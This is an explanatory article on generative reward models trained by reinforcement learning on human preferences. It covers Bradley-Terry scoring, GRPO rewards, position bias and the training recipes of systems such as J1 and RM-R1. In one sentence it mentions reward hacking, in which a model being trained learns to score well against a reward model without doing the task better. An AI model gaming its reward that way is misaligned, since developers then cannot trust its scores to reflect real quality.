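# Generative Reward Models Trained by Reinforcement Learning on Human Preferences, and Their Need for Strong Base Models

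## Scalar reward models and models that write their judgments

A reward model predicts which answers people prefer, and developers use it to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. Both are usually large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The standard reward model returns only a number for each answer. Since 2025 many research groups have used reinforcement learning to train reward models that write out their reasoning and then give a verdict or a score in text. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether these generative reward models are better than the standard kind, and about how much of their success is due to the language model they were trained from.

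Both kinds of reward model are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, an answer that a person chose, and an answer that the person rejected. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives a short example in which the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A reads "Dolphin and shark." Answer B reads "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." A counts as the better answer because B, though fuller, names three animals instead of two.

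Developers cannot collect a human opinion on every answer a language model produces during training, so they want a model that predicts those opinions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard procedure in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model by sampling answers from it and rating them with the reward model. The language model being adjusted in the last step is called the policy. Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

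### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

A preference pair records that an annotator ranked answer A above answer B, but not by how much. To turn these rankings into numerical scores, most developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It was used to rank sports teams long before it was used to rank chatbot answers (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*). The model assigns each contestant a strength, which is a positive number, and the chance that one contestant beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. For example, a team twice as strong as its opponent has a two-in-three chance of winning.

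A neural network can output any number, negative ones included, so the usual version writes each strength as the exponential of a score. Let c be the score of the chosen answer and r the score of the rejected one. Then

P(chosen beats rejected) = exp(c) / (exp(c) + exp(r)).

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(c) gives

P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c − r))) = σ(c − r),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. If someone added 100 to every score, no predicted preference would change, so a score of 1.2 means nothing until there is another score to set beside it.

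Training looks for the network parameters that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. The probability of many independent choices is a product; taking the logarithm turns it into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximise into a loss to minimise. For a single pair the loss is

loss = −log σ(c − r).

Suppose a half-trained model gives "Dolphin and shark" a score of 1.2 and the longer answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the predicted probability that people prefer the short answer is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. How hard does this pair push on the model? Differentiating the loss with respect to the gap gives −(1 − σ(c − r)), so the push has the size of the probability still missing, here 0.31. A training step raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one in proportion to that weight. Other gaps give quite different weights:

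| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2.0 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

A pair that the model gets badly wrong therefore has almost three times the weight of the ocean example, while a pair that it already orders correctly and confidently has almost none. This is mostly desirable, but a pair also gets a heavy weight if the annotator clicked the wrong button, and nothing in the formula distinguishes that mistake from the model's own.

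The logistic curve is an assumption. Sun and colleagues show that it holds if each answer has a fixed value, each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's value and chooses the answer with the higher total, and the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution. If the differences follow a Gaussian distribution instead, the result is the model Thurstone proposed in 1927.

Sun and colleagues also point out that answers in preference data are compared far less often than competitors in sport. In one public ranking of chatbots, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, and each took part in over 26,000 on average, enough to estimate each model's strength. An answer in preference data typically appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate a separate strength for it. The score therefore has to be a function of the text, so that what the network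 learns from one pair carries over to other answers with similar features, including answers that no person has compared.

### The scalar head

A language model supplies that function. For each token in a text, the model computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and its last layer converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. A scalar reward model replaces this last layer with a scalar head, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a single number. In Lambert's reference code, the head takes the hidden state at the last real token, when the network has processed the whole prompt and answer.

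The network scores the two answers of a pair separately, and the scores are compared only in the loss. The head starts untrained, while the layers below it come from the base model, the language model from which reward-model training starts. Lambert notes that developers usually make one pass through the preference data because more passes tend to overfit. Developers also usually discard information about how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer. Meta added a margin for the strength of preference to the loss for its Llama 2 models, but removed it for Llama 3 after the gains had shrunk.

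A scalar reward model takes little compute to run, at one pass through the network per answer, but it gives no reasons and cannot work through a problem in writing before scoring. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) shows a case where this hurts. In a school arithmetic problem, a man cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 for one streaming service plus two others that normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for the bundle. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16, and so overstates the saving by $8. A scalar model gave this solution a score of 0.999 out of 1. (It was trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, not on preference pairs, but its output is also a single number.) A model that first wrote a step-by-step check found the faulty line, and its score, averaged over many such checks, was 0.0015.

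### Verdicts in text

A generative reward model keeps the word-predicting layer and gives its judgment by generating text. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version alongside the scalar model. The model receives the prompt, both answers and an instruction to write "A" if the first answer is better and "B" if the second is. Training raises the probability of the correct letter, as in ordinary language-model training.

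A model that answers only "A" or "B" is still similar to the scalar model. A language model computes a raw score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. If only the tokens "A" and "B" count, the probability of "A" is σ of the difference between their raw scores, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Wang and colleagues show that when the training target leaves a small share of probability on the wrong letter (label smoothing), the loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss plus a term that restrains large gaps between the scores. Unlike the scalar model, the network processes both answers in one text and can relate one to the other, but this makes it sensitive to their order. Wang and colleagues therefore run each comparison in both orders and average the results.

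The larger change comes when the model writes before it judges. This text is called the reasoning trace, and it can alter the verdict because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. Mahan and colleagues print two traces for the ocean pair. The first is from an ordinary chat model prompted to act as judge, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. It goes through helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and level of detail, repeatedly rates B as more detailed, and picks B. Their trained model also starts by faulting A for its lack of depth, but then writes that the question asked for two species and B names three, and picks A.

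A model that writes its judgments produces different traces from one sample to the next, and its verdicts can differ too. Developers can therefore improve accuracy through majority voting, in which they sample several judgments of the same answers and take the most common verdict or the average score. Resampling doesn't help a scalar model, because it always gives the same number for the same input. Voting takes more computation, since every token of every trace requires its own step through the network.

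A generative reward model can judge answers one at a time or in pairs. *Sailing by the Stars*, a 2025 survey of reward models, distinguishes pointwise judgments, which rate a single answer (such as "3 out of 5"), from pairwise judgments, which name the better of two. A pointwise model evaluates each answer alone, as a scalar model does, and can rank any number of answers. A pairwise model compares two answers directly but needs another step to score a single answer. Wang and colleagues generate a reference answer and use the probability that the new answer beats it as the score.

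### What the benchmarks measure

All these models end up ranking one answer of a pair above the other, so they can all be measured by the share of pairs on which their ranking matches the label. Most of the figures in the literature come from a few benchmarks, and a given percentage does not mean the same thing on all of them.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench* to test whether a model ranks a verified better answer above a worse one in chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Random choice scores 50%. They built it partly because older collections of human preferences make poor tests, since annotators disagree so often that accuracy on them reaches only 60 to 70% at best. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder set, *RewardBench 2*, from new prompts from people, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

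*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can detect small errors and avoid being swayed by style. In most categories, the right and wrong answers come from the same language model, and each is prepared in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. One scalar model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. When the wrong answer had the more attractive style, even a leading reward model of the time preferred the right answer in only 46.6% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

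*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge can tell an objectively correct answer from a subtly wrong one, using 350 pairs from knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The paper puts random guessing at 50%, which is correct for a scalar reward model because it scores each answer independently of order. But Tan and colleagues run every pairwise judge twice, with the answers swapped, and count contradictory verdicts as errors. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore score about 25%, and one that always picked the answer shown first would score zero. They report 62.3% for a scalar reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and 40.9% for the Llama model itself when prompted as a judge. Some of that gap may come from the stricter rule for the judge.

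*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which measures how well a reward model agrees with 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous chatbots, and how well it picks correct answers over incorrect ones on five tests with checkable solutions. PPE leaves tied votes out of the accuracy figure, so chance is 50% on both parts. Frick, Li and colleagues also trained language models against a selection of reward models and asked people to compare the results. Among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with a worse policy, which is a reason to be cautious about a lead of a point or two on any of these tests.

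### How researchers trained the reasoning in 2024

Preference data record which answer a person chose but rarely the reasoning behind the choice, so a model that writes reasoning traces has to learn them from somewhere else.

Zhang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had another language model write the traces used to train their verifier, which checked mathematical solutions. The verifier scored each solution by the probability it gave the token "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. A yes-or-no verdict is right half the time by luck, and they found that many traces with the right verdict were poor. So they showed the trace-writing model a correct reference solution, kept the traces that still ended in the right verdict, and trained the verifier to imitate them by supervised learning. On grade-school mathematics, using this verifier to choose among candidate solutions, with 32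 votes per solution, raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

Mahan and colleagues trained a model on its own reasoning traces to judge preferences, for which no reference solution exists. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection whose labels come from AI feedback rather than from people. In one variant, the model imitated those of its traces that had reached the right verdict. It scored 67.4% on held-out pairs, about the same as the 67.75% the model scored without training when instructed to reason. Traces that reached the right verdict by luck may be part of the explanation here too. Another variant also used the traces that had reached the wrong verdict. It applied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a better output relative to a worse one, and scored 73.9%. The Bradley-Terry model trained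 on the same pairs did about as well on this familiar data, and Mahan and colleagues claimed an advantage for written reasoning only on unfamiliar data.

Critique-out-Loud, by Ankner and colleagues (2024), combined the two designs. As Mahan and colleagues describe it, the model writes a critique, and a scalar head trained with a Bradley-Terry loss then produces the score; a separate, stronger model wrote the critiques used for training. Lambert writes in his textbook that generative reward models tend to trail existing reward models on the benchmarks, although the trained models he cites all date from 2023 and 2024.

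In a side experiment, Mahan and colleagues trained the small Llama model to imitate traces by GPT-4, a much stronger model from OpenAI, and it scored 62.85% on the held-out pairs. Two further rounds of training on traces the small model had written itself raised its score to 71.73%. Its own traces seem to have helped it more than GPT-4's did. Both methods were offline, meaning the model trained on a batch of traces collected beforehand, and Mahan and colleagues listed online training as future work.

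In 2025 researchers began training generative reward models with online reinforcement learning. The current version of the model writes new traces throughout training, and a trace earns a reward when its verdict matches the human choice. The approach has since become a standard point of comparison. For example, *EnGRICH* (2026) compares supervised learning, DPO and the online method GRPO, with every model writing a critique and then choosing A or B on the same held-out pairs.

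## How agreement with human choices becomes a training reward

Researchers took the idea of rewarding a correct verdict from mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek, describes how a language model learned to reason at length on problems with known solutions. The model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a simple program compared that answer with the correct one. Nobody had to write worked solutions or grade the reasoning. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of this training because it had found that they are prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to score well without doing the task better.

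Each preference pair has a label recording which response a person preferred. Although the pair has no solution to look up, training can treat this label as the correct answer. A program can then easily check the model's verdict against the label and reward a match. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a paper from Alibaba, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this the mainstream way to train generative reward models.

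The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because the program checks agreement with a label, which usually records only one annotator's choice, and some pairs contain no human choice at all. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, used 22,000 synthetic pairs for training. For 17,000 ordinary user requests, a language model distorted the request and answered the distorted version, and that answer became the worse one of the pair. For the other 5,000 pairs, which were mathematics problems, the worse answer was one with the wrong result.

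A preference pair also has only two possible verdicts, so a random guess is right half the time. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba point out that researchers who train models on mathematics usually remove true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, or rewrite them so that the model must supply the answer. Pairwise judging consists entirely of two-choice questions.

### The pairwise and pointwise objectives

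Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon and Meta that criticises the method, write down both of its forms. In the pairwise form the model reads the two answers together. Let o be everything the model writes, the reasoning trace and the verdict. The reward is

R(o) = 1 if the verdict in o names the chosen answer, and 0 otherwise.

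Training maximises the average of R over the preference pairs and the outputs the model samples for them. Because R is either 0 or 1, this average is the share of sampled verdicts that match the labels, which is the model's expected accuracy when it samples one verdict per pair.

In the pointwise form the model reads each answer alone and ends its output with a written score. Let o₁ be its output about the chosen answer, o₂ its output about the rejected one, and s the score that a program reads from an output. Then

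R(o₁, o₂) = 1 if s(o₁) > s(o₂), and 0 otherwise.

Nobody has to decide what score an answer deserves. For the ocean pair, scoring "Dolphin and shark" 7.5 and the longer answer 6 earns the reward, and so does scoring them 6.1 and 6, because the size of the gap doesn't matter. The reward for one output also depends on the other. A trace that gives the better answer a 7 earns the reward if the other trace gives the worse answer a 6, but not if it gives it an 8. Whitehouse and colleagues call this distant supervision.

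### One training step

Suppose the ocean pair comes up in pairwise training. The model receives instructions to act as an impartial judge, write its reasoning inside one set of tags, and put the letter A or B inside another. The question and the two answers follow.

The model then samples several outputs for this prompt, say eight. Some of the traces criticize A for its lack of detail and end in B, while others mention that the user asked for two animals and end in A. A program finds the letter between the answer tags and ignores everything before it. The label is A, so each output that ends in A gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The update makes every token of the rewarded outputs a little more probable and every token of the others a little less probable. It therefore reinforces a trace with a bad argument that happens to end in A as much as a trace with a good one.

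The reward does not depend on which algorithm updates the model. *S2J* (2025), which defines the same 1-or-0 reward, lists three algorithms that can use it. Most work on generative reward models uses one of them, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

A raw reward of 1 contains little information by itself. On an easy pair nearly every output earns it, and on a hard pair it may be a rare success. Reinforcement learning therefore compares each reward with the reward that the model could expect on that input. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and this network is typically about as large as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops the second network and uses the average reward of the outputs sampled for the same input. Each output i gets an advantage,

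Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and the advantage sets the direction and the size of the push on that output's tokens.

Take eight samples of which six end in the right verdict. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. A correct output gets (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.73. Other splits give these values:

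| Correct verdicts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct output | Advantage of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

The rarer outcome gets the larger adjustment. If all eight verdicts are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the pair. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models on mathematics, adds a small constant to the standard deviation to make the result zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect output.

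Groups of samples that provide no training signal can be common. Whitehouse and colleagues sample five outputs per prompt. If a model judges a pair correctly 90% of the time and the samples are independent, all five will be correct in 59% of cases. A pair that the model always gets wrong also provides no signal, although the Bradley-Terry loss would give it close to the maximum weight.

A model that merely guesses would get nearly every hard mathematics problem wrong, so GRPO would rarely update the model on such problems. On a preference pair, however, five guesses all agree only about 6% of the time, so the model almost always gets a substantial update, even though the traces it strengthens were merely lucky. Some of this noise averages out over many pairs, but a weak judge still starts with a much poorer signal than the 1-or-0 reward suggests.

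GRPO also limits how much a token's probability can rise or fall from one batch of outputs. In its original form, it penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Researchers treat this penalty as optional. Whitehouse and colleagues kept a small penalty for their 8-billion-parameter model but set it to zero for their 70-billion-parameter model to encourage exploration.

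Papers differ on whether a wrong verdict earns 0 or −1. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) give +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. With GRPO the choice makes no difference, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation produces the same values either way. If six of eight verdicts are correct, for example, each correct one gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73 under both schemes. Whitehouse and colleagues still report a slight loss from adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts. Accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs about following detailed instructions, but rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench. Unless outputs with no readable verdict received some third value, these shifts are probably chance variation between training runs. Gaps of a few points between other recipes on test sets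 this small may also be due to chance.

### Outputs with no readable verdict

The program can reward a verdict only if it can find one in the model's output. A model may omit the tags, reach its length limit before it finishes reasoning, or rate both answers equally good. The simplest rule counts such an output as wrong. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba instead give a reward of −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict and at least 1 for a right one.

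With three levels of reward, the scale starts to matter. Suppose that five of eight outputs are correct, two are wrong and one is unreadable. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.71, so the correct outputs get +0.71, the wrong ones −0.71 and the unreadable one −2.12. If the unreadable output had counted as wrong, all three failures would have got −1.29. The penalty thus discourages bad formatting more and wrong verdicts less. It can even reinforce wrong verdicts. If seven outputs are wrong and the eighth is unreadable, the seven wrong ones are above the group's average and get +0.38 each.

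Whether a model needs a format reward depends on how well it already follows instructions. Chen and colleagues found that a format reward made no significant difference, which they attribute to their models having learned the format before reinforcement learning began. Whitehouse and colleagues also saw no gain from one, though their models had only ordinary instruction tuning. Feng and colleagues did run into formatting errors with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some of these models scored below 50% on a two-way choice, typically because of such errors, and Feng and colleagues reported every score below 50% as 50%.

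### Position bias

Pairwise judges often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Whitehouse and colleagues measured this bias in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before any further training. On JudgeBench, its accuracy was 67.4% with the answers in one order and 42.3% with them swapped. Accuracy averaged over a benchmark can hide the bias. On the part of PPE that tests for correct answers, accuracy was nearly the same in both orders (54.7% and 54.1%), but the verdict changed with the order in 44.1% of pairs.

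The easiest remedy for position bias is to instruct the model to avoid it. The standard judge prompt that Lambert reprints does this, and the *J1* prompt contains almost the same sentence. The instruction isn't enough, since the trained *J1* models still change many verdicts when the answers swap places.

Researchers can also show the model each pair in both orders during training, which exposes a partial bias toward one position. If a judge picks the first answer nine times out of ten, its rare correct verdicts on pairs with the better answer second get a large positive advantage. This doesn't work for a judge that always picks the first answer. All eight samples in a group then give the same verdict, so they are all correct or all wrong, and every advantage is zero.

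Whitehouse and colleagues tested a stricter remedy that rewards consistency. The model earns 1 only if it names the better answer in both orderings of the pair. Under the plain reward, always picking the first answer earns 0.5 on average, the same as guessing at random. Under the consistency reward, always picking the first answer earns 0, while guessing earns 0.25 on average.

Pointwise models avoid the problem because they never see two answers at once, but they can produce a tie by giving both answers the same score. *J1* reports consistent accuracy for models with 8 billion parameters. This is the share of pairs that a pairwise judge gets right in both orders, or for which a pointwise judge gives the better answer the higher score.

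| Judge | PPE correctness: consistent accuracy | PPE correctness: reversed or tied | JudgeBench: consistent accuracy | JudgeBench: reversed or tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, untrained | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Pairwise, trained on one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Pairwise, trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
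| Pointwise, untrained | 42.9% | 25.1% | 46.3% | 26.9% |
| Pointwise, trained | 53.8% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 8.0% |

Training on both response orders did not reduce reversals on PPE and reduced them somewhat on JudgeBench. The consistency reward reduced them on both, but more than a quarter of the verdicts still depended on the order. The larger *J1* model, trained on both orders, still reversed its verdict in a little over 20% of pairs.

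The table favors the pointwise judges, though, because only the pairwise judges must choose the better answer in both orders to be counted correct. When each pair appears in a single order, the pairwise judge trained on both orders scores 59.2% on PPE correctness, ahead of the pointwise judge's 53.8%. Feng and colleagues instead average the accuracy over the two orders, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% rather than zero.

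Developers can also deal with position bias when they use a finished reward model to train a policy. In the training that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, a generative reward model compared each of the policy's answers with a reference answer. For any one prompt the order was always the same. Position then favoured or hurt every answer in the group alike, and GRPO removes whatever the whole group has in common when it subtracts the mean. (A bias strong enough to decide every comparison would again leave nothing to learn.)

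### Tied scores

The pointwise reward requires the chosen answer's score to be strictly higher, so a tie gets no reward. This encourages the model to give the two answers different scores, and in the *J1* experiments training cut ties from about 25% of pairs to 9% on PPE. Some ties remained even though the prompt allowed any score from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1.

Averaging several scores for each answer breaks most of the remaining ties. With 32 scores per answer, the pointwise judge's accuracy on PPE correctness rose from 53.8% to 60.7%. Some of this gain doesn't require better judgment, since tossing a coin for the 9.4% of pairs that were tied would have added almost 5 points. So when a paper reports that averaging greatly improved a pointwise model, it helps to know how many ties the model produced from a single sample.

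### Three meanings of "trained by reinforcement learning"

Papers use the same description, "trained by reinforcement learning", for generative reward models that were prepared in very different ways, and these differences affect any claim about what the agreement reward can do.

Some models go straight from ordinary instruction tuning to the agreement reward. The *J1* models started from Meta's Llama Instruct models, and Feng and colleagues took the same route with small models from Llama and Qwen, Alibaba's open family. Their training as judges used only reinforcement learning, but the models could already follow instructions and write passable reasoning. In mathematics, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without instruction tuning first, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes. The better-known R1 first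 imitated curated examples of long reasoning.

Other reward models start from a model that has already learned to reason. *Reward Reasoning Model* uses only reinforcement learning for its own training and contrasts this with methods that need existing reasoning traces. But its base models had been "distilled" from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate that much larger model's outputs. The distillation took 800,000 examples, according to Chen and colleagues, who built half of their own models on similar base models. It did not necessarily teach the models to judge, but it did teach them to reason at length, which the agreement reward then builds on.

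The remaining models get a warm start, which is supervised training on example judgments before reinforcement learning. For the other half of their models, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a preference pair with its label and asked for reasoning that justified the labelled choice. About 8,700 of these traces were enough for the warm start. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), which trains a judge of stories, also used a stronger model's judgments for its warm start, but discarded those that were inconsistent or changed with the order of the answers. The pairs whose judgments were discarded still had human labels, so they were used in the later reinforcement learning.

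These cases are easy to confuse because *Rewarding Creativity* uses "cold start" to mean the supervised stage, while *RM-R1* uses it to mean that there was no supervised stage.

Chen and colleagues compared training with and without a warm start, and concluded that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without a warm start, its traces grew steadily longer, but its reward fell sharply near the end of training. With a warm start, the reward rose smoothly. Their accuracy figures support this conclusion less strongly. On RewardBench, their full recipe improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by 5.6 points. Reinforcement learning alone contributed 3.7 points, a more detailed judging prompt added 1.3, and the warm start added the last 0.6.

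## The case for training reward models to reason

Researchers train reward models to reason because judging often requires reasoning. A judge often has to check a solution's steps or solve the problem again to tell whether the solution is right. Choosing between two pieces of advice requires deciding which qualities matter for that question and weighing them. A scalar reward model has to do all of this in one pass through the network. Its computation depends on the length of the text, not the difficulty of the judgment, so a short proof with a subtle error gets no more computation than an equally long list of ocean animals. A generative reward model can use more computation on a hard case by reasoning for longer or judging several times.

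*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model from the company DeepSeek. The model picked the right answer in 59.8% of the pairs in the correctness part of PPE, and in 91.6% when the prompt included the correct solution. It could compare an answer with a solution quite well, but it usually had no solution. A judge that works one out first should therefore do better, provided that it gets the solution right.

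Written reasons also let people inspect a judgment, which a bare score does not. Chen and colleagues show a trace in which their model, RM-R1, compares two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The model gives accuracy 40% of the weight because the question is medical. It then marks down the longer list for including skin lesions and vision loss, which it calls untypical, and picks the other answer, which matches the label. A reader can check these claims and find that the one about vision loss is doubtful, since sickle-cell disease can damage the retina.

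The last part of the argument is that the agreement reward doesn't require written reasons for the model to imitate, so the model can discover useful ways of reasoning during training. *Reward Reasoning Model* offers some evidence that such training changes how a model reasons. After reinforcement learning, words associated with self-checking appeared in 63% of its 32-billion-parameter model's judgments, up from 53% in the base model's. But counting words such as "wait" doesn't show that the checks were any good. Whitehouse and colleagues report that their J1 models learned to set out criteria, write reference answers and re-examine their conclusions. The prompt asked for criteria and, where helpful, a reference answer, so only the re-examination arose unprompted.

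### Four systems and their training

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a trend toward reward models that state their criteria before they judge. People, another language model, or the reward model itself can write these criteria. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 write their own.

DeepSeek-GRM takes a prompt and any number of answers. It writes principles, which are criteria suited to that prompt, then critiques the answers and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues call the model pointwise because every answer gets its own score. But it processes all the answers together, whereas the pointwise version of J1 processes one at a time. DeepSeek-GRM can therefore compare answers directly, and their order can affect its output.

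Liu and colleagues chose this design after a small experiment with principles. They had GPT-4o write principles and scores for each test item four times, and kept the principles whose scores agreed with the label. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, Google's open, instruction-tuned Gemma model with 27 billion parameters scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered ones. GPT-4o benefited less, scoring 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with unfiltered ones and 77.8% with filtered ones. Nobody can filter this way in practice, because it requires the label, but the results suggested that a model could judge better if it learned to write better principles.

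RM-R1 first classifies the request as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem and compares both answers with its solution. For chat, it writes a weighted list of criteria, justifies the weights, and evaluates the answers against the list. The prompt lays out this procedure only for versions built on ordinary instruction-tuned models, while versions built on models that had already learned to reason get a short instruction to judge.

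The Reward Reasoning Models (RRMs) also compare two answers and write a long trace before the verdict. J1 comes in pairwise and pointwise forms, with traces of about 500 tokens for most pairwise versions and 300 to 400 for the pointwise one. The four recipes differ in almost every other respect:

| System | Base model | Data for reinforcement learning | Warm start | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
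| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma-2-27B, without instruction tuning | 237,000 examples | 186,000 judgments and 1.07 million general instruction examples | +1 if the best answer gets the highest score, otherwise −1 |
| RRM | Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 7B and 32B | up to about 420,000 pairs | none | +1 for the right verdict, otherwise −1 |
| RM-R1, instruct versions | Qwen-2.5-Instruct, 7B to 32B | 64,000 pairs | 8,700 traces | +1 for the right verdict, otherwise −1 |
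| RM-R1, distilled versions | Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 7B to 32B | about 73,000 pairs | none | +1 for the right verdict, otherwise −1 |
| J1 | Llama Instruct, 8B and 70B | 22,000 synthetic pairs | none | 1 for the right verdict or order of scores, otherwise 0 |

People supplied only some of the labels. In the RRM data, GPT-4o labelled 80,000 pairs, and a program that checks final answers labelled another 180,000. DeepSeek-GRM also trained on single answers to checkable questions. For these answers, it received the reward only if its score matched the label exactly.

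The warm starts differ as well. For DeepSeek-GRM, an earlier DeepSeek model judged each example three times. Liu and colleagues discarded judgments that disagreed with the label, and dropped examples the model judged correctly all three times as too easy. For some examples they told the model which answer was best, but it then sometimes skipped the reasoning in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. They cite this as a reason to add online reinforcement learning, in which the model has to reach the verdict without the hint. RM-R1's warm start also used hints. Claude wrote the first version of each trace, and o3 was given the right answer to rewrite the roughly one quarter that ended in the wrong verdict.

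DeepSeek-GRM also needed a fairly strong penalty for drifting from its starting point during reinforcement learning. With a weaker penalty, the model tended to collapse on a few parts of the benchmarks, such as RewardBench's chat category. The largest J1 model was trained without this penalty, so the right setting evidently depends on the rest of the training setup.

### Judging with and without written reasons

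The central claim is that a model judges better if it reasons in writing first. To test this, *Reward Reasoning Model* compares its models with DirectJudge, a control that uses the same base models and training data but gives its verdict immediately. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Category | DirectJudge 7B | RRM 7B | DirectJudge 32B | RRM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
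| Difficult chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Average | 80.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

Written reasoning greatly improved scores on mathematics and code, which make up the reasoning category. Results in the other categories were mixed, and the 32B model's score on difficult chat fell by 4 points. The average across categories therefore rose only slightly. The difference between categories fits the argument about checking, since mathematical solutions have steps to check, unlike most friendly replies.

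Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with different results. As a control, they trained the 32B Qwen model on all of RM-R1's data to output only the correct letter. It averaged 77.4% across three benchmarks, compared with 81.2% for RM-R1. The gap was largest on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 everyday scenarios, where RM-R1 scored 73.0% and the control 65.9%. On RewardBench they were almost level, at 91.4% for RM-R1 and 90.9% for the control. Here, written reasoning seems to have helped with more than mathematics. But RM-R1 also had a warm start on reasoning from Claude and o3, while the control learned only from the labels.

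DeepSeek-GRM provides a narrower test. Without its written principles, its average score over four benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 67.5%. The model still wrote critiques, so the 2.4-point drop measures the value of stating criteria first, not the value of writing in general.

DirectJudge and the Qwen control both read the two answers together and output a verdict as text, and none of these controls is a scalar reward model. Comparisons with those two measure what written reasons add to a model that otherwise only names the winner. A scalar model trained on the same data might have done better or worse than either.

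### What reinforcement learning adds

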